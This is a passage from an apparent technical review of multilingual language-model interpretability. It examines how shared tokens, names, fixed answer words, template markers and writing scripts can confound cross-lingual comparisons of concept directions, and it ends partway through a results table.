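The researchers also measured how well the models predicted these words in a sentence. Both cognates and false friends were easier to predict than comparable words that exist in only one language, but only when the two languages shared the word's vector. In the reading studies that supplied the sentences, Dutch–English bilinguals read cognates faster than other words, but they did not read false friends faster. Only the model that shared vectors for cognates but not for false friends reproduced this pattern.

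Frequency explains most of the models' advantage. A shared vector is trained on every occurrence of a word in both languages, which makes the word easier to predict even if it means something else in half of them. Once the researchers accounted for frequency in both languages, the advantage for false friends was no longer statistically significant. A model that handles cognates especially well therefore hasn't necessarily connected their meanings.

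### Why overlap helps during training

Blum and colleagues argue that token overlap helps because it makes languages harder for a model to tell apart. They trained tiny models on facts about births and deaths in two invented languages that shared tokens only for names, cities and years. Nearly every model recalled facts almost perfectly in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Identical names and cities therefore did not guarantee a common representation.

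According to their account, a model builds separate representations if it learns to recognise the language before it learns the facts. This is more likely when the language is *informative*, meaning that it helps to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities. It is also more likely when the language is *extractable*, meaning that the model can easily recognise it from the tokens.

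The researchers tested extractability by changing the tokens. Almost every whole-word token identifies the language, while a model with single-letter tokens needs several to identify it. The models with letter tokens transferred more facts. Transfer became worse when the researchers wrote one language in lower case and the other in capitals, so that the letters again revealed the language. They tested informativeness by adding facts that made the answers either equally common in both languages or more unevenly distributed between them, and transfer was worst when the distribution was uneven.

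Shared vocabulary would then help because it makes the language harder to recognise, while a script such as Greek identifies it immediately. The case-changing experiment supports this explanation well for the invented languages. Extending it to real languages relies on an interpretation of earlier findings, and real languages also differ in grammar and vocabulary, differences that the invented languages mostly lack.

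If the account is right, we would expect genuine sharing to produce a correlation between overlap and agreement, so the correlation does not prove a surface confound.

### Early agreement that does not last

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced the subject with its name in another language, and checked at each layer whether the model's predictions stayed the same. They got each layer's predictions by applying the model's output step to that layer's activations.

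Ai and colleagues compared two similar models, XLM-R, with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, and XLM-V, with about 900,000. A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, so languages with the same script share fewer fragments. In XLM-R, activations for the two versions of a statement were very similar in early layers, but agreement between predictions fell sharply in the last layers. In XLM-V, agreement rose in the last layers and was slightly better overall. They attribute the early similarity in XLM-R to shared script and the late agreement in XLM-V to meaning.

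Their result goes against Qi and colleagues' guess that larger vocabularies would make models less consistent. But it does not isolate the effect of shared script, because XLM-V also divides its vocabulary among languages differently.

That division has a large effect of its own. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models, each with a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. They varied how many languages shared the vocabulary, from 419 down to two. A tokenizer for fewer languages has more tokens for each language and splits its words less. They measured agreement as the share of sentences whose activation was closer to that of their own translation than to that of any other sentence.

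Using a tokenizer that covered fewer languages raised agreement a great deal in layers 0 to 8 of 16. In layers 9 to 15, agreement was high with either the 419-language or the five-language tokenizer. For English and German, agreement first reached 90% at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. But covering fewer languages did not improve transfer, measured as how much adding English to the training text helped a model predict the other language. The average effect stayed within half a percentage point whichever tokenizer was used. English helped French the most, made little difference for German, and slightly hurt Arabic and Chinese.

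Agreement in the first half of a model can change substantially with the tokenizer while transfer stays the same. The tokenizer can also hide agreement. If it breaks Yoruba into many small pieces and English into few, the two languages may look further apart in early layers than in later ones.

### What follows for concept directions

These experiments measure facts, word vectors, task accuracy and sentence matching, so applying their results to concept directions is an inference. One step of that inference follows from the definition of the difference-in-means, at least at the very start of the model.

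Suppose a researcher averages the starting vectors of all tokens in a text. If token $t$ has the vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ and makes up a share $p_i(t)$ of text $i$, the average for that text is $\sum_t p_i(t)\,\mathbf{e}_t$. Subtracting the mean of the negative texts from that of the positive ones gives

$$\mathbf{d}_L = \sum_t \delta_L(t)\,\mathbf{e}_t, \qquad \delta_L(t) = \bar{p}_L^{+}(t) - \bar{p}_L^{-}(t).$$

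Each token counts in proportion to how much more common it is in the positive texts than in the negative ones. If the vectors of different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two directions would be

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_A,\mathbf{d}_B) = \frac{\sum_t \delta_A(t)\,\delta_B(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \delta_A(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \delta_B(t)^2}},$$

and only tokens that occur in both languages could add to it.

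If ten tokens in each language are linked equally strongly to the label, and three of them are cognates such as "excellent" with the same label in both languages, the cosine is 0.3. If one of the three is instead a false friend with opposite labels, such as "angel", which means "sting" in Dutch, the cosine drops to 0.1. So a false friend can lower the agreement between two sentiment directions as well as raise it.

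Neither Jaccard overlap nor its frequency-weighted version includes $\delta$, so neither can show whether the shared tokens cancel between the two classes. Three cognates in an otherwise separate vocabulary could matter more than thousands of shared tokens that are equally common in both classes. A useful measure would therefore count shared tokens separately in the positive and negative texts of the contrastive dataset itself.

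Real token vectors are not perpendicular, and the groups that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that translations can have similar vectors. This similarity would raise the cosine above the value in the formula, and the increase would be related to meaning. Without it, the cosine can be low even when the concept is the same. In the two copies of English, a sentiment direction computed from one copy's token vectors would probably be almost perpendicular to the direction computed from the other's.

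The formula no longer holds once the layers start mixing information between tokens. The risk is probably greatest in the first half of the model, where the tokenizer and shared script have their clearest effects. Agreement that is high from the first layer and then declines is more suspect than agreement that builds towards the middle. Middle layers can also be affected, since Kallini and colleagues found strong effects of shared form at layer 6 of 12.

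The choice of activation also matters. An average over all tokens includes the shared words themselves, and the Dutch–English results suggest that their activations can be similar in both languages up to the last layer. The activation at a final full stop contains information about an earlier "excellent" only if the model has carried it there. Using the last token should therefore reduce the influence of shared forms, though it cannot rule it out.

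The risk of confounding is greatest for language pairs with many cognates and a common script, such as English with Spanish, French, German or Dutch, and Russian with Ukrainian. Loanwords can create the same risk between unrelated languages, such as English and Indonesian. In the web text used by Kallini and colleagues, tokens with a similar meaning in English made up about 19% of the Spanish and German text, 17% of the Turkish and Swahili, and 9 to 10% of the Chinese and Arabic. A different script therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each shared token may distort the comparison more in distant pairs, because the model has less other information to distinguish the two uses.

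## What else stays the same when a prompt changes language?

Two languages share cognates and loanwords only if they are related or have been in contact, but some text appears unchanged in every language version of a dataset. Translators leave many names, numbers and pieces of code as they are, and researchers often keep the same answer labels. The chat template, the marker tokens that separate the user's message from the model's answer, doesn't depend on the language.

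Most of what stays the same across languages is equally common in both classes, so it cancels out in a difference-in-means. Names can be an exception in datasets of true and false statements, because they may correlate with the label.

### Names in true and false statements

No particular word makes a statement true, whereas a positive review usually contains positive words, so researchers often create false statements by swapping one entity for another. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) used 1,500 claims of this kind in eight languages, taken from Qi and colleagues' question set. One true claim is that Colorado borders Wyoming, and one false claim is that Croatia borders Bulgaria. "Wyoming" is spelled the same in the English, Portuguese, Polish, German and Turkish versions, and "Colorado" in all of these except the Polish, but Croatia is "Kroatien" in German and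 "Hırvatistan" in Turkish.

If true and false statements use the same sentence templates equally often, the template words cancel when one class's average starting vector is subtracted from the other's, leaving only the names. Two languages that spell those names alike would then have "truth directions" with a cosine close to 1 before the model's first layer.

In later layers, the effect depends on the number of claims. As a made-up example, take $n$ true and $n$ false claims, each with a different object. Suppose that each object's name adds a vector of length $m$ to the activation, perpendicular to all the others, and that the concept part has length 1. After the subtraction, the leftover names have a combined length of

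$$k = m\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With $m = 5$ and 100 claims per class, $k$ is 0.71, which would give two unrelated concepts a cosine of 0.33. With 750 claims per class, the cosine would be 0.06. Both figures assume that the same names appear in the same claims in both languages.

A systematic link between names and truth would be worse, because adding claims would not shrink it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, a classifier that uses only the words of a statement does little better than guessing, which suggests that any such link is weak there. The claims of Ahmad and colleagues need a separate check. French, for example, is an official language of many countries, so its name could be more common in true claims than in false ones.

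### Shared names and consistent facts

How well a model translates names also helps to predict whether it knows the same facts in two languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They defined consistency as the number of facts a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. They also had each model translate the subject and object of every fact, such as "France" and "Paris", and used the success rates to measure subject and object alignment. Across the 136 language pairs, consistency correlated with subject alignment at more than 0.7 in every model, and with object alignment at more than 0.5.

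Wyoming is spelled the same in English and German, so a model can "translate" it by copying. Languages that share spellings for place names will therefore tend to have higher alignment scores, whether or not the model represents the places the same way in each language.

Liu and colleagues also looked at individual facts. When a model couldn't translate either of a fact's two entities in either direction, it was consistent in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with 12 to 64% of all cases, depending on the model. They conclude that alignment may be a prerequisite for consistency. Another possibility is that names a model can't translate often belong to obscure people and places that it has little information about in any language. They also report that over 99% of consistent facts in the Gemma and Qwen models were aligned. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one successful translation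 out of four was enough to count as aligned, and the largest Gemma model met that standard for nearly every fact.

In a more informative experiment, Liu and colleagues added the subject's English name to each non-English question, so that a Japanese question about the capital of France also contained "France" in Latin letters. Consistency rose from 0.39 to 0.55 in OLMo-13B, a model trained mainly on English, and from 0.78 to 0.83 in the largest Gemma model. Replacing the original name with the English one usually helped less than adding it, and in the smallest OLMo model it lowered consistency from 0.27 to 0.24. Accuracy improved most in languages with non-Latin scripts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of shared tokens with English.

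The English name must have helped the models find the fact, because only correct answers count toward this gain in consistency, and making the prompts look more alike would not be enough to produce it. Part of the gain follows from higher accuracy alone, since a model that knows more facts in each language will also get more of them right in both. Adding English names may help a model use what it knows, but it also puts identical tokens into every language version, which complicates research on concept directions.

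In *Analysing Cross-Lingual Transfer in Low-Resourced African Named Entity Recognition*, Beukman and Fokam (2023) trained a model to mark names of people, places and organisations in one of ten African languages and tested it on the others. They counted a shared name only if it had the same label in both datasets, so "John" as a person did not match the "John" in the company name John Deere. The correlation between this count and transfer was 0.73. However, even name recognition can transfer without shared names. Amharic, which has its own script, shared none with the other languages, but training on it still transferred reasonably well to Swahili, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin.

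A name can have the same effect even when its spelling changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) describes an SAE feature in Llama-3.2-1B that is active mainly in Russian text. In a German sentence about a Russian chess player, it fires on her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The model has probably learned something real about Russian names. But if most of the positive texts in a dataset mentioned Russians, this feature could add to the agreement between two languages much as a shared token would.

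### Numbers, punctuation and code

Punctuation can also be linked to a concept. Enthusiastic reviews probably contain more exclamation marks than neutral ones in many languages, so the same token would contribute to each language's sentiment direction. In most other datasets, punctuation should cancel in the subtraction, so the larger risk is in counting shared features.

Andrylie and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B for features that are common in one or more of 15 languages. Those shared by at least nine languages were mostly in early to middle layers. In the early layers, the language-specific features that the researchers interpreted responded to parts of words, function words and punctuation, so some of the shared features may do the same. The search also favoured such features because it kept only features active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in at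 least one language, and a feature for sentiment or truth would rarely be that common.

The same punctuation mark can still produce different activations depending on the language around it, even in the first few layers. In one English sentence, the comma activated early-layer features that are mostly specific to English.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, found that some of the most widely shared features in a very different task fired on punctuation. Five models solved the same maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers examined nine features that were consistently active across languages just before the final answer. Six of them marked the boundary of the answer, typically by firing on a full stop or colon. Bogdanov and Huang explain that these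 features work across languages because the answer is always a number. Another of the nine, in one model, fired on the colon after "JSON", the data format the models had to answer in.

The proportion of active features shared between two languages ranged from 4 to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B to 87 to 96% in Gemma-3-4B. To test whether the shared features contained information about the problem, the researchers replaced their values with values from another language and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. If so, values from a different problem should disrupt the prediction more than values from the same problem. With ordinary SAEs, this happened in five of the seven layers tested. In the Gemma layer, values from a different problem were slightly less disruptive (0.0081 against 0.0088 per feature). Gemma's high overlap is therefore poor evidence that it reasons about a problem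 the same way in each language, since about as many features are shared whatever the problem.

Code creates a similar overlap in a model's output. When Andrylie and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-1B towards another language while it was writing code, the comments changed language but the syntax stayed English.

### Fixed answer words and letters

Ahmad and colleagues translated their instructions but kept TRUE and FALSE as the answer words in every language. In a German prompt, the question of whether the claim is true is in German, but the two answer options are in English. They scored each claim by how much more likely the model was to produce TRUE than FALSE as the next token.

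Keeping the answer words the same in every language makes the scores easier to compare. If the model had to answer "wahr" in German, a difference from English could arise because the tokenizer splits the word differently or the model has seen it less often. Both answer words also appear in every prompt, for true and false claims alike, so their presence cancels out in a difference-in-means.

The answer the model is about to give stays the same when the prompt changes language. The researchers read the activation at the end of the prompt, where a model that judges correctly is about to write TRUE after a true claim and FALSE after a false one. These English words are the same for all eight languages, so a truth direction computed from this activation may partly capture the model's preparation to write them. The steering direction that Yuan and Vlachos studied had this problem within a single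 language.

Some results suggest that the answer word is not the whole explanation. In Arabic, the preferences of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model barely separated true from false claims, scoring 0.523 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the model's activations in a middle layer scored 0.871, so the activations contained information about truth that the model's preferences barely reflected.

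Ahmad and colleagues also measured the angle between the truth direction in the last layer and the answer-word direction, which favours TRUE over FALSE. It was close to 90° in every language, including English. They warn that this reveals little about how well a model answers, because a cosine of 0.05 can be enough to separate the classes. The angle is more useful for comparing languages, because if two truth directions each had a cosine of 0.05 with the answer-word direction, that direction would contribute only $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ to the cosine between them. A model could still represent its coming answer along other directions, particularly before the last layer.

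Three relations (twin cities, shared borders and official languages) account for 1,098 of the 1,500 claims, or 73%, which the paper rounds to two thirds. All three concern whether two entities belong together. A direction that separates true from false claims of this kind may therefore track whether two names are associated rather than whether the claim is true, as Marks and Tegmark saw in the early layers of their model. Keeping the answer words fixed does not show which of the two it tracks.

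Some prompts use fixed letters instead. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which measures factual evidence from the probabilities that models assign to text, includes a template in eight languages with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The French version has "(A) Vrai" and "(B) Faux", and the Hindi and Thai versions also keep the Latin letters. A truth direction computed at the end of this prompt could therefore partly reflect whether the model is about to write A or B. Unlike with answer words, researchers can swap the options in half of the prompts so that A doesn't always mean true. With TRUE and FALSE, the closest equivalent is to translate the answer words and check whether the directions still agree.

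### Where researchers read the activation

In a chat model, the last token before the answer is usually a template marker, which is the same in every language. One good reason to read the activation there is that the marker has the same starting vector after true and false claims, so the difference-in-means at that position is exactly zero before the first layer. Any difference in later layers has to come from the preceding text.

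The last word of the claim is less suitable. The English claim about Colorado ends with "Wyoming", whereas the Turkish version ends with the verb "paylaşıyor" ("shares"). Reading both languages at the last word would compare a name that varies between claims with a verb that stays the same.

The fixed marker is a bigger problem when nothing is subtracted, because it can make whole activations more similar across languages. In an extreme case that Ahmad and colleagues caught, a bug made one tokenizer silently drop all non-Latin text, leaving every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt identical and empty. Whole activations would have matched perfectly across the three languages. A difference-in-means would have been zero, which would have exposed the error.

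Even after the subtraction, the activation at the end of a prompt may reflect the response format. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) separates the identity of the last token from its role. Replacing the final colon of a prompt with a full stop barely changed the truth directions, especially in the later layers where they emerge. Removing the word "Answer" from the end had a larger effect, making the directions very similar to those from statements with no prompt. So the particular token probably matters less than whether the model is about to answer.

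One of the features that Bogdanov and Huang examined fits this explanation. In Llama-3.2-3B, it fires on "ist" in German, "es" in Spanish and a colon in Chinese, in each case just before the answer. The feature is shared across languages and doesn't depend on one token, but it represents that an answer comes next. If a prompt format led the model to prepare different answers for the two classes, similar features could end up in a concept direction.

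The last token may also miss part of the concept. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the assumption that the full stop in "Boston is in the US." contains everything the model has worked out about the statement's truth. If less of this information reaches the last token in Yoruba than in English, the directions could differ there even though the model represents the concept the same way earlier in the sentence. Laurent and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of each word or phrase for a similar reason, citing evidence that the last token is an unreliable guide to sentiment in Llama models.

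No published study appears to have computed the same concept direction at several positions in several languages and compared the results. The closest is *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), which reports that averaging over tokens worked better than using the last token, but its vectors represent the language of a text, not a concept within it. Bogdanov and Huang recorded activations at many distances from the answer, but their main results are averages over those distances.

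In the missing experiment, which would be fairly simple, researchers would compute a truth direction in each language at the end of the claim, at the final template marker and as an average over the claim's tokens. If the directions matched across languages only at the template marker, the response format would be a likely cause. If they also matched within the claim, before any request for an answer, the format could not explain that match, although shared names still could.

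## Does comparing languages with different scripts remove the confound?

A common remedy for shared tokens is to compare two languages whose scripts have no letters in common, such as English and Mandarin. These languages can't share a token like "excellent", which is spelled the same in English and French. This removes most of the terms that could raise the cosine between two directions at the start of the model, so any remaining agreement is better evidence for a shared concept than agreement between English and French.

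Disagreement is harder to interpret because English and Mandarin differ not only in script but also in grammar, vocabulary and the amount of text that models train on, and any of these could lower the cosine. Von Rad and colleagues face the same problem in interpreting their finding that English helped Arabic and Chinese less than French and German. They conclude that poor tokenization alone doesn't explain the difference. But French and German are also related to English, so these four pairs can't separate the effect of script from that of relatedness.

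A stricter test changes the script and keeps the language. This is possible where speakers write one language in two scripts (digraphia). *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) gives Serbian (Latin and Cyrillic), Malay (Latin and Jawi) and Punjabi (Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi) as examples. Serbian is especially convenient because its two alphabets correspond almost perfectly, so a simple program can turn "knjiga" (book) into "књига" and back without changing anything else.

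### One Serbian sentence in two scripts

For *One Language, Two Scripts*, Sripad Karne wrote 30 sets of three English sentences: an original, a paraphrase with different words, and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate translated them into Serbian Cyrillic, and a program converted the Cyrillic into Latin letters. Karne then ran all the versions through five Gemma-3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and listed the SAE features active at the last token of each sentence in three or four layers per model. Each SAE had 65,536 features.

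Averaged over all models and layers, the Jaccard overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts. It was about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, and 0.47 when the paraphrase was in the other script. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts overlapped by 0.28, and unrelated Serbian and English sentences by 0.19.

The averages hide a large effect of model size:

| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
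|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrases, both in Latin | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrases, both in Cyrillic | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrases, two scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, both in Latin | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

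In the largest model, an overlap of 0.65 means the two versions share about 79% of their features, if both have the same number of features. In the smallest model, a sentence resembled its own transliteration barely more than it resembled an unrelated sentence in the same script. Karne emphasises that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing does. This is clearly true for models with at least 4 billion parameters, but the two changes have about the same effect at 1B, and changing the script has the larger effect at 270M.

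If the sentences end with a full stop, as sentences normally do, the last token, which is the one compared, is identical in both scripts, and any feature that responds to a full stop counts as shared. Unrelated sentences would share those features too, so the full stop could explain much of the 0.28 baseline but not the rise to 0.58. The baseline doesn't control for text specific to one sentence, such as a number, that is written the same way in both scripts.

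Sharing an alphabet made very little difference by itself. Unrelated English sentences overlapped more with Serbian in Latin script than with Serbian in Cyrillic by only 0.003 to 0.018, depending on the model. This suggests that a shared alphabet does little to confound comparisons at the last token, although unrelated sentences contain few words that could match.

Karne also checked whether differences in token count predicted the overlap, and found almost no relationship (r = 0.055). This rules out sentence length as an explanation, but not other effects of tokenization.

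A bigger limitation is that the two versions contain the same words in the same order. A model could learn that "knjiga" and "књига" are one word and treat them alike without having any concept that it also uses for English. The paraphrases across scripts partly address this because they use different words. Their overlap was 0.46 to 0.49 in every model, well above the baseline in all but the smallest. Still, the experiment mainly shows that features can be independent of spelling, which doesn't establish that they are independent of language.

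In the same 27B model, Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, written in the same script, had a feature overlap of 0.50. So changing the language may alter the features more than changing the script does, although this figure and the one for changing the script come from different sentences and layers.

Thirty sets of sentences is also a small sample, and Karne did not change any features to test their effects. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) did change activations, using single words. They gave Gemma-2-9B a prompt to translate a word from Hindi into Italian and saved the activations at the word's last token. They then inserted these into a prompt to translate a different word from Malayalam into Italian, and measured how likely the model was to produce the Italian for the Hindi word. The probabilities were nearly the same at every layer whether the Hindi word was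 in Devanagari, its usual script, or in Latin letters. At least for single words, the part of the activation that determines the translation seems to work the same way in both scripts.

### Features that do depend on the script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Karne's. They used a program to romanize text, rewriting languages such as Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. In both the original and romanized versions, they looked for neurons and SAE features that are active mainly for one language. The sets found in the two versions overlapped little, with a Jaccard index typically below 0.3, and the features for romanized text had almost no overlap with those for English. The pattern persisted in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, even though these larger models could translate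 romanized text fairly well.

Both results can be right, because the two studies count different features. Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only those that distinguish one language from the others. A model may well have separate features for recognising Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters, but a single feature for negation in both scripts.

The features that Verma and colleagues studied should also have little effect on a difference-in-means, because they belong mostly to the language part of the activation, which the subtraction cancels.

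### Latin spelling inside the model

Two texts with no letters in common can still be linked by a third spelling that the model produces internally. Saji and colleagues found evidence of this with the logit lens, the method Ai and colleagues used to read a prediction from each layer. When Llama-2-7B was asked to translate "door" from French into Hindi, pieces of the Latin spelling "darwaza" appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari word appeared. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanization.

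They found it in six of the seven languages they measured, all except Chinese, but it was far from constant. At the first token of a word, a Latin piece had a probability above 0.1 in at most about 1% of cases, even in the layers where this was most common. At the last token, this rose to as much as 20% of cases in most languages.

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studies transliteration, where a model rewrites a word in another script without translating it. In one example, Llama-2-13B converts "kaduva", the Malayalam word for tiger, from Malayalam script into Devanagari. The Latin pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" appear in layers 20 to 40, although neither script is Latin. The researchers repeated this with about 130 words, five models and five target scripts (Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek). At each step of writing a word, they checked each of the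 last ten layers to see whether the top prediction was a Latin piece of the word, with a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared for every target script, and more often than in the tasks that Saji and colleagues had used earlier.

Transliteration is a task about spelling and sound, so it probably produces more romanization than ordinary reading does. Gurgurov and colleagues also point out that the logit lens shows what one can decode from a layer, which isn't necessarily what the model uses.

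If something similar happens when a model reads, names and loanwords could match without sharing a token. Luigi, the waiter from the invented restaurant reviews, is "Луиджи" in Russian. If the model represents both forms partly by a shared spelling or sound, his name could add the same vector to the English and Russian sentiment directions. This is an inference, because latent romanization concerns words the model is about to write, while researchers usually compute concept directions from text it reads. But the SAE feature mentioned earlier does fire on a Russian chess player's name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters.

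### A direction for script itself

Script can also be a direction in its own right. Gurgurov and colleagues used 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its native script and in Latin letters. For every layer $l$, they computed

$$\mathbf{v}^l = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^l_{\text{Latin}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^l_{\text{native}}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{h}}^l_{\text{Latin}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^l_{\text{native}}\rVert},$$

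which is a difference-in-means with script as the concept. Adding a multiple of this vector at all layers made the model answer Hindi questions in Latin letters, mostly without changing what it said. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

They then averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and tested the result on languages not used to compute it. It usually switched Cyrillic, Greek, Thai, Chinese, Japanese and Korean scripts to Latin. Applying it in reverse did not lead to any one script, as Polish sometimes drifted towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic. The direction therefore seems to represent a rough contrast between Latin and all other scripts.

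The mechanism that selects a script seems to carry over between languages too. When researchers copied the outputs of five attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from a run on Devanagari text, Llama-3.1-8B continued romanized Hindi prompts in Devanagari every time. Heads they identified on Hindi or Arabic also worked for most of the five other languages they tested, including Russian and Greek. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) uses similar vectors in speech recognition, for example to transcribe spoken Italian in Cyrillic.

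In most contrastive datasets, every text in a language has the same script, so the script direction cancels, but it may not when texts mix scripts. Suppose positive reviews in both Hindi and Arabic contain more English words in Latin letters ("super", "best") than negative ones do. Both sentiment directions then contain some of the Latin-script vector, even if the Hindi and Arabic reviews never share an English word. If this Latin-script part is half as long as the concept part, two unrelated sentiment concepts would have a cosine of 0.2. Researchers can check for this by counting Latin letters in each class.

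### What disjoint scripts still have in common

Some languages that seem to have different scripts share characters. Japanese mixes its own syllabic scripts with Chinese characters, and *CORI* (2024) notes that Chinese uses many of the same characters. The word 失望 ("disappointment") looks the same in both languages and would be common in negative reviews in either, so it could be a surface confound just like "terrible" in English and French. Other shared words are false friends, such as 大丈夫, which means "all right" in Japanese and "a real man" in Chinese.

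*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) reports a neuron overlap of 0.644 between Chinese and Japanese, higher than between Chinese and any of the 13 other languages it covers. English is second at 0.505. Shared characters are a natural explanation for the high overlap, but Japanese has also borrowed many Chinese words, and we can't tell from the overlap value how much is due to spelling and how much to meaning.

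Texts in different scripts can share tokens even if they share no letters. Computers store each character as one or more bytes, and a tokenizer with no token covering a character falls back on tokens for those bytes. Gurgurov and colleagues note that newer tokenizers, such as Llama-3's, split Devanagari this way. Characters in different Indian scripts often share bytes. The letter for "k" is stored as E0 A4 95 in Devanagari and E0 AE 95 in Tamil script, so two of the three bytes match, and Hindi and Tamil texts could share tokens for them.

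Digits, punctuation and foreign names in Latin letters add more token overlap. *One Form to Transfer Them All* uses a corrected measure that ignores punctuation, and still reports an overlap of 0.066 for Russian and Polish, which have different alphabets. That is almost half the 0.149 for English and Spanish. For Hindi and Urdu the overlap was only 0.007. A different script therefore removes nearly all the token overlap in some pairs but leaves a noticeable amount in others.

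### Training on a common spelling

If script keeps languages apart, giving them a common spelling should bring them closer. *One Form to Transfer Them All* tested this by training models from scratch on three versions of the same text: the native spelling, a romanized version, and a phonetic transcription in the International Phonetic Alphabet. The main models learned eight languages at once, but the researchers also trained small models on two languages each. They taught these a task in one language, recognising what a user wants from a short request, and tested them in the other. The table gives the token overlap in the eight-language tokenizers and the best transfer score in the two-language models, where 1 would be perfect:

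| Pair | Overlap: native | Overlap: romanized | Overlap: phonetic | Transfer: native | Transfer: romanized | Transfer: phonetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 0.149 | 0.154 | 0.059 | 0.588 | 0.578 | 0.332 |
| Russian–Polish | 0.066 | 0.200 | 0.104 | 0.490 | 0.610 | 0.480 |
| Hindi–Urdu | 0.007 | 0.066 | 0.243 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.400 |
| Tamil–Malayalam | 0.004 | 0.195 | 0.127 | 0.213 | 0.573 | 0.500 |

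Hindi and Urdu are so close in speech that many linguists consider them one language, yet almost nothing transferred between them in their native scripts. Romanization hardly helped, probably because Urdu spelling usually omits short vowels, so a program spells the same word differently in Latin letters for each language. Phonetic transcription restored the vowels, and the transfer score rose from 0.03 to 0.40. In every pair, the version with the most token overlap had the best transfer score or came within 0.01 of it.

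These results are about what a model learns, not about an artifact of the test texts. A low cosine between the Hindi and Urdu directions in such a model could be accurate, because the model may have learned two separate concepts. The effect was much smaller in the models trained on eight languages. At the largest size, about one billion parameters, models trained on the same task in all eight languages scored an average of 82.9 out of 100 with native spelling, 84.5 with phonetic transcription and 84.9 with romanization.

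Romanization is an unreliable control in existing models because a model that learned Hindi in Devanagari may understand romanized Hindi poorly. If transliterating the Hindi half of a dataset weakens the match between its direction and the English one, the cause could simply be that the model understands the romanized text less well. When the researchers fine-tuned their largest native-spelling model on romanized text, its average score fell from 82.9 to 64.0. Commercial models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Script Gap* (2025) gave five models identical health questions in Indian languages, once in the native script and once in Latin letters, and the romanized versions scored 5.4 points lower on average. Serbian avoids this problem because both of its scripts are in everyday use.

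Romanization can also destroy part of the meaning. Alphabetic languages lose little. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026), models trained on romanized text did about as well as native-script models for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. Chinese loses more. In *What If Chinese Were Latinized?*, Zheng and Zhou (2026) trained small models on either Chinese characters or Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling, with tone marks. In Pinyin, the words for "rights", "power" and "with full effort" are all "quán lì". Given pairs of sentences, the Pinyin models chose the grammatical one 61.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the character models. "He" and "she" also become identical ("tā"), so a researcher who romanized Chinese to study a gender direction would erase much of the contrast.

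### English and Mandarin

English and Mandarin combine different scripts with different ancestry, which makes them one of the cleanest widely studied pairs. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, measured how much five models share between them. Instead of directions, they looked for clusters of similar token activations in a mixture of English and Mandarin text, and treated each cluster as a concept. They then took 5,000 English sentences with Mandarin translations and computed what proportion $p(c)$ of each sentence's activity belonged to each concept $c$. The shared mass of a pair is

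$$\sum_c \min\bigl(p_{\text{en}}(c),\, p_{\text{zh}}(c)\bigr),$$

which is 1 if the two sentences use the same concepts in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. For a baseline, the researchers shuffled the Mandarin sentences so that each English sentence had the wrong translation.

| Model | True translations | Shuffled pairs | Average excess | Largest excess in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
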